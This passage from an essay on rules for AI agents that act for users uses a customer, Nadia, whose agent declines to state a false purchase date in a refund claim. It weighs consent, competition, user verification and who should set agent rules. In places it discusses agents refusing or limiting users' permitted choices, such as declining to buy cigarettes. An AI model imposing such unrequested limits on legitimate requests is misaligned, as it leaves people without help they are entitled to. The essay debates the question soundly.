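Programmes that relax the limits for approved organisations also have drawbacks. Applicants have to reveal who they are and what they are working on, and a capable amateur may be unable to get access because the programmes are for organisations. It is also unclear how users of the stricter version will react. They might accept a limit more easily if they see it as a matter of qualifications, as most people accept that only pharmacists may hand out certain drugs, or they might resent it more because they know the same model will do the work for somebody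 else.

Verifying users would do little for refunds. Knowledge of how to attack a network can be dangerous or useful depending on who has it, but no customer has a good reason to deceive a shop about a date. The exception would be a retailer's fraud team that wants fake claims to test its own checks, and in that case the shop has agreed to the deception.

### Does this get round people's consent?

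If people tolerate more limits on a delegate than on themselves, a company or government could exploit the difference. It could use agents to impose a rule that people would reject if it applied to them directly, then wait while they delegated more and more of their lives to those agents. According to this objection, Nadia agreed to save herself some typing but never agreed to an honesty rule.

Part of the reply is that the shop has a claim too. Nadia's consent matters for limits on things that are hers to decide, and what happens to the shop's money isn't one of them. If a human assistant refused to write the letter and didn't ask her permission to refuse, few people would say that he had violated her autonomy. She is also as free as before to write to the shop herself.

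That reply is weaker if it stops being practical for Nadia to act for herself. If shops one day accept claims only from agents, a limit on agents would become a limit on people, and it would need the same kind of public approval as a law. The reply also fails for limits meant to protect Nadia. If her agent refuses to buy her cigarettes, the shop's rights can't justify the refusal, and she may be putting up with it only because she hasn't found the setting that turns it off.

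A reasonable test of whether users have meaningfully agreed to a limit is whether they still accept it after the agent has told them about it and explained how to act without the agent. If acceptance collapses once they know, the maker was relying on their ignorance. Even informed acceptance covers only the agent. People who are content with robotaxis that keep to 65 mph haven't agreed to speed limiters on their own cars, and a legislator would be wrong to cite their contentment as support for such limiters.

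### Will users just go elsewhere?

Nadia can try another agent, and some users surely will, since principals in the die-roll research preferred dishonest delegates when they could choose. OpenAI counts on this kind of competitive pressure. It gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market".

Competition is a good remedy for needless limits, because honest users leave an agent that wrongly refuses them. But it also creates pressure to weaken limits that protect outsiders, such as a shop the agent deals with, because outsiders aren't the agent's customers and can't switch to another agent.

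An agent that limits its user may lose few users. A rule that applies only to known falsehoods doesn't affect most people with a broken coffee machine, and those it does affect have to find another agent, trust it with their accounts and explain the problem again for one claim. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, flatly rejects the idea that such rules are irrelevant because anyone can download and alter capable open models. Most people don't run their own models, and the rule still applies to everyone who keeps using the agent.

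Honest users could even gain from such limits. Suppose a shop takes ten days to check each claim, but pays within a day if the claim comes from an agent that won't pass on a known lie (these figures are invented). Honest customers would then choose the restricted agent to get their money nine days sooner, for much the same reason that flat-swappers in Ao and Wu's model might choose agents that can't cheat. The shop would need a reliable way to tell which agent sent the claim, and it should still limit its trust because a customer can lie to her own agent.

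But if the few dishonest users all switch to a less strict agent, the shops are no better off, even though the first maker is no longer involved. Protecting the shops requires a rule that binds every maker, which is a reason to put the most important limits into law.

### Who should write the rules?

A handful of unelected employees at OpenAI and Anthropic write rules for agents used by a very large number of people. Like the patient savers in Cologne, they may underestimate how many people their rules affect.

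OpenAI shares some of this worry. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers a chain of command, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as the company setting boundaries, developers directing their apps within them and users directing the work. But OpenAI still decides where the boundaries go, so the chain of command only reduces the problem.

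An agent with no rules wouldn't be neutral either. Its maker would still have decided, without giving the shop a say, that it should send whatever date Nadia chooses.

The objection is weakest when the maker only applies a rule that a legislature has already made. Lying to get a refund, for example, was fraud long before agents existed. But many requests aren't covered by such a clear rule. Nadia might ask the agent to say that the machine "stopped working after less than a year of proper use", because she was away for a month and didn't switch it on during that month. The statement may be true, but it is meant to mislead. Lawyers might disagree about whether it is illegal, and honest people might disagree about whether it is wrong. The maker then has to use its own judgment, and a cautious maker would leave the sentence up to Nadia, perhaps with a warning that the shop may ask when she bought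 the machine.

Publishing an agent's rules helps because users who know them can choose another agent and critics can challenge them. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, but it can ignore the answers. Shops, landlords, insurers and everyone else who receives an agent's messages have more at stake in these rules than most users do, so they would have good reason to want a say in them.
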